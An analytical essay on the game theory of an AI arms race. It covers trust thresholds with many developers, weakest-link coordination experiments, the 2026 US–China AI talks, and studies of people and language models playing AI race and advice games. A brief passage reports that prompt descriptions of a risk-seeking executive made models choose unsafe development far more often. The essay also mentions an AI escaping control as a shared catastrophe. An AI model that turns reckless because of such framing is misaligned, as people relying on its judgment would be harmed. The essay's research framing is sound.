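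Matching alone kept participants competitive in both dilemmas, in their feelings and attitudes as well as their choices. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. The theory predicts this difference because a cooperative opening gives someone who wrongly expected an aggressor a reason to reconsider, but shows someone who prefers to win only that the other side is easy to exploit. Matching a rival's moves exactly can therefore preserve a misunderstanding indefinitely, even though it sounds fair.

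### Whether stated preferences can be believed

Senators have good reasons to tell a researcher that they would most like both sides to disarm, and few reasons to admit to wanting a nuclear monopoly. The pattern Plous found would also appear if both sides secretly wanted a monopoly, claimed to prefer mutual disarmament, and correctly judged that the other side wanted a monopoly too. Survey answers alone can't distinguish this from misperception. Aumann's objection to promises applies here too, because a side can benefit from saying it prefers mutual disarmament whether or not it does.

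Private records are better evidence, especially if their writers never expected the rival to read them. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a contractor's 1995 study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. The study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike.

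The officials may have wanted to look peaceful in retrospect, although the arms race was over by then. One episode is harder to explain as a performance, because no Americans were there to see it. During a 1972 exercise, Soviet officers briefed their country's leaders and estimated that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industrial capacity.

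This supports one half of Plous's account, that Americans misread Soviet aims. It doesn't establish that Soviet leaders ranked mutual disarmament first. A government can fear an attack and still want superiority, perhaps because of that fear. When a state takes steps that would hurt its chances of winning, those steps are stronger evidence of its aims than anything it says.

### What Washington thinks Beijing wants

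Many people in Washington assume that China ranks winning first. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the prevailing beliefs there that the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI, that the first to finish will gain a permanent advantage, and that the only rational response is to build as fast as possible while denying China chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes a similar winner-takes-all view to policymakers and most think tanks. Both essays criticise these beliefs, so they may present them in their most extreme form, but President Trump's slogan about winning AI and the congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project fit the description.

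People who think China is racing point to what its companies say and build. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba is investing heavily in AI, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself. The Chinese government keeps close control of the technology industry, so it could presumably stop such projects if it disapproved. If superintelligence does bring a decisive advantage, a cautious rival can't wait for Beijing to formally announce that it is racing.

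Others think the evidence is weak. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticizes the commission's recommendation on these grounds. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development and that the companies pursuing superintelligence are mainly in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is intent on such a race.

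China's chip purchases offer some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). We would expect a country trying to reach superintelligence first to buy every good chip on offer. But China may also want a supply that Washington can't cut off, which would make sense whether it was planning a long race or no race at all.

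The two governments may also define winning differently. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological lead, which they described in 2024 as the dominant aim in American politics. China could want factories full of robots and independence from American suppliers without caring who first builds a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that may not hold if companies approach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same project and reach opposite conclusions.

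### How a belief in a race can create one

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* goes further, arguing that the story of a US–China race for a decisive strategic advantage is largely untrue but could become self-fulfilling. This is worse than the mistrust in the example above, where both states prefer restraint throughout and could still discover that they share this preference. If American behaviour persuades Chinese leaders that superintelligence will determine who rules the world, their preferences may change so that T exceeds R, even though China had shown little interest in such an advantage before. Better information about China would then no longer help, because the original American belief would have become correct.

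The story also suits some of the people who tell it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces how technology companies have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation in an essay. According to Lawfare, advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand. A company can have a commercial motive for saying something true, so this doesn't settle what China is doing. But a Chinese analyst who takes Silicon Valley's statements for Washington's policy could overestimate how determined the American government is, and an American who treats Alibaba's ambitions as Beijing's could make the same mistake about China.

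Chinese observers can judge American motives just as harshly. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026, as the two governments prepared for talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 nations. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened, and thought this would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They therefore took the request to talk as a sign of weakness, when it might have been a sign that the United States wanted restraint.

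Not everyone in China took this view. In an assessment published in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026 before the end of November. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing on guardrails when they met in Beijing in May. Officials then held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second presidency shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that these discussions went ahead even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

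At the September summit, the governments agreed to hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of AI in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reported this in *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they promised faster work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

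Even the name of the dialogue differed between the two accounts. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers to call the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use his term. Yet *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American announcement of an "SI Dialogue" beside a Chinese announcement of an "AI Dialogue", in otherwise almost identical wording. The difference probably did no harm, but a foreign official who didn't know about Trump's preference might think that Washington had announced an interest in superintelligence in the usual sense.

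Xi and Trump took opposite positions in public. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it might threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They disagreed again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

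Taken at face value, Xi's and Trump's statements imply that China ranks restraint first and the United States does not. But a country that is behind gains when the leading country slows down, so Xi would have reason to call for caution even if China planned to keep racing. Trump may be more willing to accept restraint than he sounds, since he tells voters that he will accept no limits while his officials discuss them.

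The Shenzhen meeting produced one specific understanding. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

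Each government can interpret these events to fit what it already believed. Bessent sees the chip limits as a precaution against a dangerous rival, while the commentators who predicted them in July see further proof that Washington wants to hold China back. The military understanding does little to change either view, because a state determined to build superintelligence first could sign it without slowing down. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If either government offered to let outsiders inspect its largest AI projects, the other would learn more about its aims, because a state that wanted above all to win would have much more to lose by making that offer.

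## Why restraint is harder with many developers

The American and Chinese governments could learn to trust each other and still fail to stop a race, because several companies compete within each country and other states may join in. Each additional developer that could undermine mutual restraint makes restraint riskier, even if every developer's first choice is for all of them to hold back.

### When one racer spoils restraint for everyone

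Suppose n developers choose at the same time whether to race or hold back, and restraint works only if nobody races. A developer that holds back gets R if all its rivals do the same and S if any of them races. A developer that races gets T if all its rivals hold back and P otherwise. If R is greater than T, universal restraint is an equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone, however many developers there are.

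But each developer now has to trust all its rivals at once. If each rival restrains with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n − 1 of them do so is p^(n − 1). Restraint is the better choice when

p^(n − 1) > p*,

where p* is the trust threshold for two developers. In the earlier example where wealth grows a thousandfold and a race has a 30% chance of failing, the threshold is 32%. The table shows how sure a developer must be of each rival at that threshold, and at the thresholds of 1/9 and 2/3 from the first section.

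| Number of developers | Threshold 11% | Threshold 32% | Threshold 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 32% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 57% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 78% | 88% | 96% |

At a threshold of 32%, a developer that is 80% sure each rival will show restraint should also show restraint if it has one rival or four, but should race if it has nine.

Larger gains from cooperation can make up for this, but they have to grow very quickly with the number of developers. Take the first section's assurance game, where T is 4, S is 0 and P is 2, and suppose each rival is 80% likely to restrain:

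| Number of developers | Chance that all rivals restrain | R needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 41% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 13% | 17 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 141 |

R measures value rather than wealth, so if each extra unit of wealth is worth less than the last, wealth would have to grow even faster than R.

More developers may also reduce R. In the model of Han and colleagues, developers race for a prize, and careful ones who finish together divide it. In a short race, R is therefore 0.5 with two developers and only 0.2 with five, while a lone racer still takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the chance of disaster must pass these levels:

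| Number of developers | All do better if all are safe | The race is an assurance game | Imitation leads to safe development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

The last column comes from the formula 1 − 1/(1.5NH), where N is the number of developers and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The values rise with N because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Adding developers doesn't weaken their shared interest in safety, since the first threshold stays at 33%. But the model assumes that they divide a fixed prize, so each developer's expected share shrinks as the group grows. A benefit that everyone can enjoy at once, such as a lower risk of extinction, doesn't shrink in this way.

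### When developers' choices are linked

The formula p^(n − 1) assumes that developers choose independently, which is unlikely, since they share much of their evidence and may answer to the same regulator. Suppose there is a probability c that some common influence leads all of a developer's rivals to make the same choice, and that otherwise each rival decides alone. If each rival still restrains with probability p overall, the chance that they all do is

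cp + (1 − c)p^(n − 1).

With ten developers, a threshold of 32% and c at one half, a developer needs to be 63% sure that each rival will show restraint, compared with 88% if the rivals choose independently. If the rivals always choose alike, it needs to be only 32% sure, the same as with a single rival. Linked choices help because one racing rival does as much harm as nine, so for any given p, it is better for rivals to fail together than on separate occasions.

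Governments can create such links by holding their own companies to a common rule. If ten companies work in two countries, each government then has only one rival to trust. This may be hard for governments to do. Roussel and colleagues, whose moratorium model treats each state as a single player, acknowledge that many smaller contests take place within each state. For example, American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

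### Weakest-link, best-shot and threshold games

The harm one racer does depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that a group gets the sum of what its members contribute to a public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution. If neighbours each build one section of a flood wall, the lowest section determines whether the town stays dry. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough. Threshold games, in which a group succeeds if enough members contribute, fall between these extremes. The experiment in Frankfurt and Barcelona described earlier was a threshold game.

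AI development has features of all three. Avoiding a shared catastrophe is a weakest-link problem if any developer near the frontier could build a system that escapes control and harms everyone. The most optimistic developer may then set the risk for all. Finding a way to align such systems is closer to a best-shot problem, because one developer's method could serve everyone if that developer shares it and the others use it. Slowing the race may be a threshold problem if a few leaders hold so much of the world's computing power that nobody else could soon build anything as dangerous.

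Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two states by pointing to this kind of concentration, in talent as well as computing power, but they give no figures for it. They accept that more states might become able to build superintelligence, and they expect that additional players would narrow the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. Their model also ends when one state succeeds, although they note that the loser might still build a superintelligence. If it did, the weakest-link problem would remain even with a careful winner, unless the winner could also make the others careful.

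Weakest-link problems do have the advantage of discouraging free-riding, because nobody can neglect their section of the flood wall and stay dry by relying on the neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this.

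An agreement that still works when some developers race requires less trust but brings back the temptation to free-ride. With ten developers, a threshold of 32% and unchanged payoffs, a developer would need to be 88% sure that each rival will hold back if a single racer makes restraint fail, 76% sure if restraint still works with one racer, and 64% sure if it still works with two. But the payoffs may change. If a lone racer poses no danger, it can win safely, so T rises and may exceed R. An agreement can therefore leave out developers that are too far behind to win, but it needs to include every leader.

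### Agreements among the leaders

Suppose three of the ten developers are far ahead of the rest. If no one else could build a dangerous system soon, then at a threshold of 32%, each leader needs to be 57% sure that each of the other two will hold back, rather than 88% sure of each of the other nine. The outsiders still matter, because one of them might steal a model or make an unexpected discovery. If the chance of this is 20%, and it does as much harm as racing by a leader, each leader must be 63% sure of each of the other two. If the chance is 50%, each must be 80% sure. If it is above 68%, each leader does better by racing, even if it trusts the other two completely.

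Leaders can also use their lead to pay for caution. Suppose they are 12 months ahead of the best outsider, measured in months of progress at the usual pace. How long they stay ahead depends on how much they slow down, and on whether the outsiders slow down too:

| Leaders' pace | Outsiders keep their usual pace | Outsiders slow by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 16 months |
| Half the usual pace | 24 months | 48 months |
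| Three quarters of the usual pace | 48 months | No limit |

The last column could apply if outsiders depend on the leaders' published research or copy their products. With a three-month lead, every figure would be a quarter as large. A coalition of leaders can therefore gain much more time by slowing down than by stopping, but it has to start while its lead is large.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shorten that lead. Each release lets every outsider start from the same level, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Outsiders still need a great deal of computing power to train something better, so the leaders may keep some advantage. But if a downloaded model could itself cause a catastrophe, safety would depend on everyone able to run it. With 1,000 such users and a threshold of 32%, a developer would have to be 99.9% sure of each one.

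If a coalition of American companies and their allies protected its lead by denying China chips, Beijing might see the coalition as an attempt to win the race. An agreement between leaders from both countries would be harder to reach, but it would leave fewer capable rivals outside.

### How large groups lose cooperation in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known experiments on weakest-link games. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. In dollars, each player received 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 0.10 times the player's own effort. Effort here corresponds to the care a developer takes. These are some of the payoffs:

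| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose effort level 7, but any common level of effort is an equilibrium. If players choose only between 7 and 1, R is 1.30, S is 0.10, and T and P are both 0.70, so the trust threshold is 50%. By the group-size formula, a player in a group of 14 to 16 must be about 95% sure that each of the others will choose 7 for it to be worth choosing 7 too.

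Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) reports that players in groups of this size began with widely different efforts and quickly moved down. By the tenth round, 72% of them had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free for some of these groups, and 84% of players chose 7 immediately, rising to 96% by the fifth round, so they evidently understood the game. But when effort became costly again, 84% of them reached the lowest level within five rounds, despite their recent success.

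Players in fixed pairs faced the same payoffs, and 90% of them reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Small group size therefore explains only part of the result, since partners who stayed together could also influence each other's later choices. Crawford adds that beliefs about group size can be self-fulfilling. Most people seem to think high effort is a good bet in a small group and a bad one in a large group, and this shared belief is enough to make it true.

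Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, gathered results from several experiments with variants of this game. The table gives the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 (best) | Lowest effort was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
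| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the drop in cooperation comes from adding a third player. If AI developers behaved like these students, an agreement between two of them would be weak evidence that three could reach one.

When payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, groups of nine settled at or near their first-round median rather than sliding to the bottom. This suggests that early restraint would last longer if one careless developer could not spoil it. However, *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) points out that the two games also differed in how much a player lost by departing from the rest, so the different results may not be due only to the use of the median.

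### What has restored cooperation

To explain how large groups succeed outside the laboratory, Weber tested whether they could grow from small ones. In all five groups that started at full size, with 12 students each, the lowest effort fell to 1. In other sessions, two students played first and others joined, nearly always one at a time, until 12 were playing. In nine of these sessions, newcomers could see the lowest effort from every earlier round, and everyone knew this.

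Three of the nine groups were still at the highest effort when they reached 12 members, and two more held a lowest effort of at least 3 for two or more rounds at that size. In the other four, the lowest effort fell to 1, in three cases by the time the group reached 12 members. In three sessions where newcomers could not see the group's history, the lowest effort was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

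In a related experiment, one participant, the manager, decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and cooperation broke down. Two of them started over, grew more slowly, and built groups of 12 in which the lowest efforts were 6 and 7.

These results support starting an agreement with two leading developers and admitting others gradually, with a record that newcomers can inspect. But Weber's newcomers waited quietly for a fixed payment until they joined, whereas AI developers outside an agreement can keep racing. A small coalition can therefore grow this way only while outsiders are too far behind to undermine its restraint. Weber also acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show how to fix a large group that has already settled on low effort.

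In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), Brandts and Cooper tried raising the gains from cooperation for groups already stuck at low effort. Four players acted as employees of a firm, and each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour cost an employee 5 points, and everyone received a bonus for every hour worked by the member who worked least. With a bonus of 6 points, an employee needed to be 94% sure that each colleague would also add ten hours before it was worth doing so. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 groups.

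The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 for most groups. Of the 38 groups that had been stuck at zero and got a higher bonus, 27 were above zero ten rounds later, and in 15 all four members were working the full 40 hours. Pausing and restarting the game at the old bonus had no such effect.

The size of the bonus increase made surprisingly little difference. A bonus of 14 requires 71% confidence in each colleague (Brandts and Cooper give 76%, which doesn't match their payoffs), while a bonus of 8 requires 85%. Yet 7 of 24 stuck groups reached full effort with the largest bonus, compared with 8 of 14 with the two smaller ones. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal to change together. Groups were more likely to recover if several members responded strongly at once.

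This matters for the argument from abundance, because a modest gain that all developers see at the same moment may do more for cooperation than a very large one that each notices separately. The improvement also sometimes outlasted its cause. The bonus later returned to 6 in ten groups. Eight of them had climbed above zero by then, and four of those eight kept or regained their earlier level. But effort collapsed in the much larger groups at Texas A&M when it became costly again, so it is risky to expect the same persistence from a dozen developers.

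Communication also seems to help small groups more than large ones. As described earlier, two-way messages removed most of the failures in pairs, but Weber cites two studies from 2001 in which large groups still struggled to cooperate when their members could communicate.

Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude from their survey that failure to reach the best equilibrium is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart found that groups of eight did better when they played for longer. One group in six reached the best equilibrium over 10 rounds, three in six over 30, and five in six over 90. But Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, found no such benefit in a larger experiment with groups of four. Only 3 of 38 groups succeeded over 10 rounds and 4 of 40 over 50. The task was hard, because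 players needed 87% confidence in each of the others to justify aiming for the best equilibrium.

Relationships between the players may matter more than time. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) found in *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* that groups whose members felt close were very likely to reach better equilibria. Rival companies and governments start with little of that closeness.

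Much larger groups can do even worse. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) compared groups of ten with groups of more than 80 in a simulated bank run. When the better choice was risky enough, the large groups settled only on the worse outcome, while results varied among the groups of ten. Few AI developers are near the frontier, so the groups of ten are the closer comparison, unless dangerous models become available to everyone.

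Large groups did succeed in the experiment in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), where players could leave a group and groups could merge. Larger groups also produced higher returns, which gave players a reason to join. In most sessions, small groups that worked at full effort attracted others and grew, and members learned not to panic when effort briefly dipped. An alliance of careful AI developers could attract members in the same way if it shared computing power, research or customers. But players could escape a careless partner by leaving the group, while an AI developer that leaves an agreement is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else.

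## How people and language models play AI race games

Most of the experiments described so far used abstract games that didn't mention AI. Other researchers have asked people and language models to act as companies or governments in an AI race. Many of these players raced even when mutual restraint would have given both sides higher payoffs, but their choices depended on the payoffs much less than the theory predicts.

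### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people completed a race online, each playing a company competing against one other company. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

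Unsafe development also earned more in each round, as the first section's deadlock table shows. But at the end, a winner that had chosen it might suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. A loser kept its earnings from the rounds. The chance of a setback was a maximum, m, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The experimenters set m at 10%, 60% or 90% and left the other rules unchanged.

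Over a whole race, two companies that are always safe expect 59 points each (1 a round plus half the prize), and two that are always unsafe expect 68(1 − m) each. Both companies therefore do better when both are safe once m passes about 13%.

An assurance game also needs R to exceed T. A company that is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 2.4 points a round and the whole prize, so T is 121.6(1 − m). R exceeds T only when m is above 51%. The three versions of the race are therefore quite different games for players who pick one policy and stick to it:

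| Maximum risk | R | T | S | P | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock | none |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Assurance game | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Assurance game | 3% |

We would expect nearly everyone to race when the maximum risk is 10% and almost nobody to race when it is 90%. But after the first round, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The change from a deadlock to an assurance game between 10% and 60% had a small effect, while the fall in the trust threshold from 68% to 3% between 60% and 90% had no effect.

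One reason may be that players could change course during the race. Against a rival that is always safe, a company needs only one unsafe round to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, one unsafe round carries a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium once players can mix safe and unsafe rounds. When the maximum risk is 90%, the equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

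But this doesn't explain the result either. The experimenters built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival, and start unsafe and then copy the rival. When players strongly tend to imitate successful ones, the model predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. To bring the model close to what people did, the experimenters had to add a lot of random behaviour and give earnings only a weak influence on which strategies players imitated.

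### What people responded to

People's choices followed their rival's more closely than they followed the risk. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who chose unsafely in the first round also tended to do so later. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices in the race.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The pattern did not hold after a player's own unsafe choice. In the experimenters' simpler analysis of all situations combined, players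 who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. Unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate from the habits that produced the lead.

These patterns also come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters ran after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. They added the 10% version later, because people's behaviour in the other two versions differed from what they had predicted.

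The tendency to match a rival's unsafe choices may well carry over to companies, but the players knew much more than a real company would. Their screens showed the rival's progress and accumulated risk, and the instructions gave the exact chance of a setback. The experiment therefore leaves out the disagreements about danger and the doubts about a rival's aims that can make an assurance game hard to solve. Also, only the winner lost earnings in a setback, whereas a loss of control could harm the loser and everyone else.

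### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development, next to the figures for people.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
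| People (after round 1) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, were unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 came closest to making the best choices under the payoffs. It was unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk, where the game is a deadlock, and in almost none at the highest, where it is an assurance game. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it was also safe at the middle level, which is also an assurance game.

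GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human average, but the best predictor of people's choices was what their rival had just done, and the model's choices had little to do with that. People also varied much more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among people, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent many companies would therefore probably make the companies far too alike.

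A model's behaviour also depended heavily on how the prompt described the company's chief executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking of six levels raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company could use such a description to make a cautious model reckless without any change in the payoffs.

We also don't know how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models compared with people didn't include Qwen2.5-7B and may do much better on this test. Without their results, we can't tell whether a model that chose safe development had weighed the risk or merely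 reacted to the word "safe".

### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of GPT-5 nano or GPT-5.4 nano. In theory, adding companies should have made restraint harder, as in the model of Han and colleagues, because safe companies split the prize more ways. By the same calculation as before, R exceeds T only when the maximum risk is above 51% with two companies, 69% with three, 78% with four and 83% with five. At a maximum risk of 60%, all companies playing safe is therefore an equilibrium between two companies that stick to one policy, but not among three or more.

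The models showed no such pattern:

| Number of companies | GPT-5 nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4 nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe development much more often in these races than in two-company races, where it did so a little over half the time. But Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-company version, and enlarging the group also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the prompt. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, so these results are much weaker evidence about the effect of group size than the weakest-link experiments with people.

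Position in the race mattered for one of the two models, GPT-5 nano. When it was given no description of its company's chief executive, it made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it led or shared the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. With a risk-seeking description, the pattern reversed, to 63% when it was in the lead and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal happened because companies that had already made more unsafe choices were more likely to be in front.

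### Stories in place of payoff tables

Government officials are more likely to ask a language model for advice on a difficult situation than to give it a payoff table. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,535 such situations. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. The description covers how good or bad each of the four outcomes would be, without using numbers.

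Each model advised the two sides separately. Cobben and colleagues then checked whether the two answers together led to the highest total payoff, which in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt requires both sides to cooperate. These are the shares of scenarios in which that happened:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
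| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A self-interested adviser would never recommend cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but might well do so in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this pattern. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, recommended cooperation more often in the dilemma than in the stag hunt. They may have treated the dilemma as a moral choice and the stag hunt as a gamble with their client's safety. If so, evidence that a race is an assurance game might not make their advice more cooperative.

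The ten-point difference between the two averages is at best a rough measure of the effect of raising R above T, because the stories also differed in other ways. Nearly all the dilemmas included negative payoffs, while none of the stag hunts did. GPT-5.1 both wrote the scenarios and screened them for quality, although two people who classified a sample of 30 from the text alone agreed on 26. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may give different advice.

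Small changes to the text had large effects on the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of jointly best outcomes in dilemmas and games of chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When they gave the models only the payoffs for the dilemmas, without the story, the result was mutual defection 91% of the time. An analyst who reduces a policy question to a table of payoffs before consulting a model may therefore get more competitive advice than one who describes the situation.

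The researchers also added descriptions of institutions that might help the two sides cooperate. Across all the types of game, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of jointly best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In chicken, models often pressed ahead once they predicted that the other side would give way, and collisions rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. This fits the point that trust encourages restraint in an assurance game but racing in chicken. The mediator's success is harder to apply to governments, because the prompt simply described the mediator as trustworthy, and real rivals would first have to agree on one.

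### Secrecy and broken agreements in role-play

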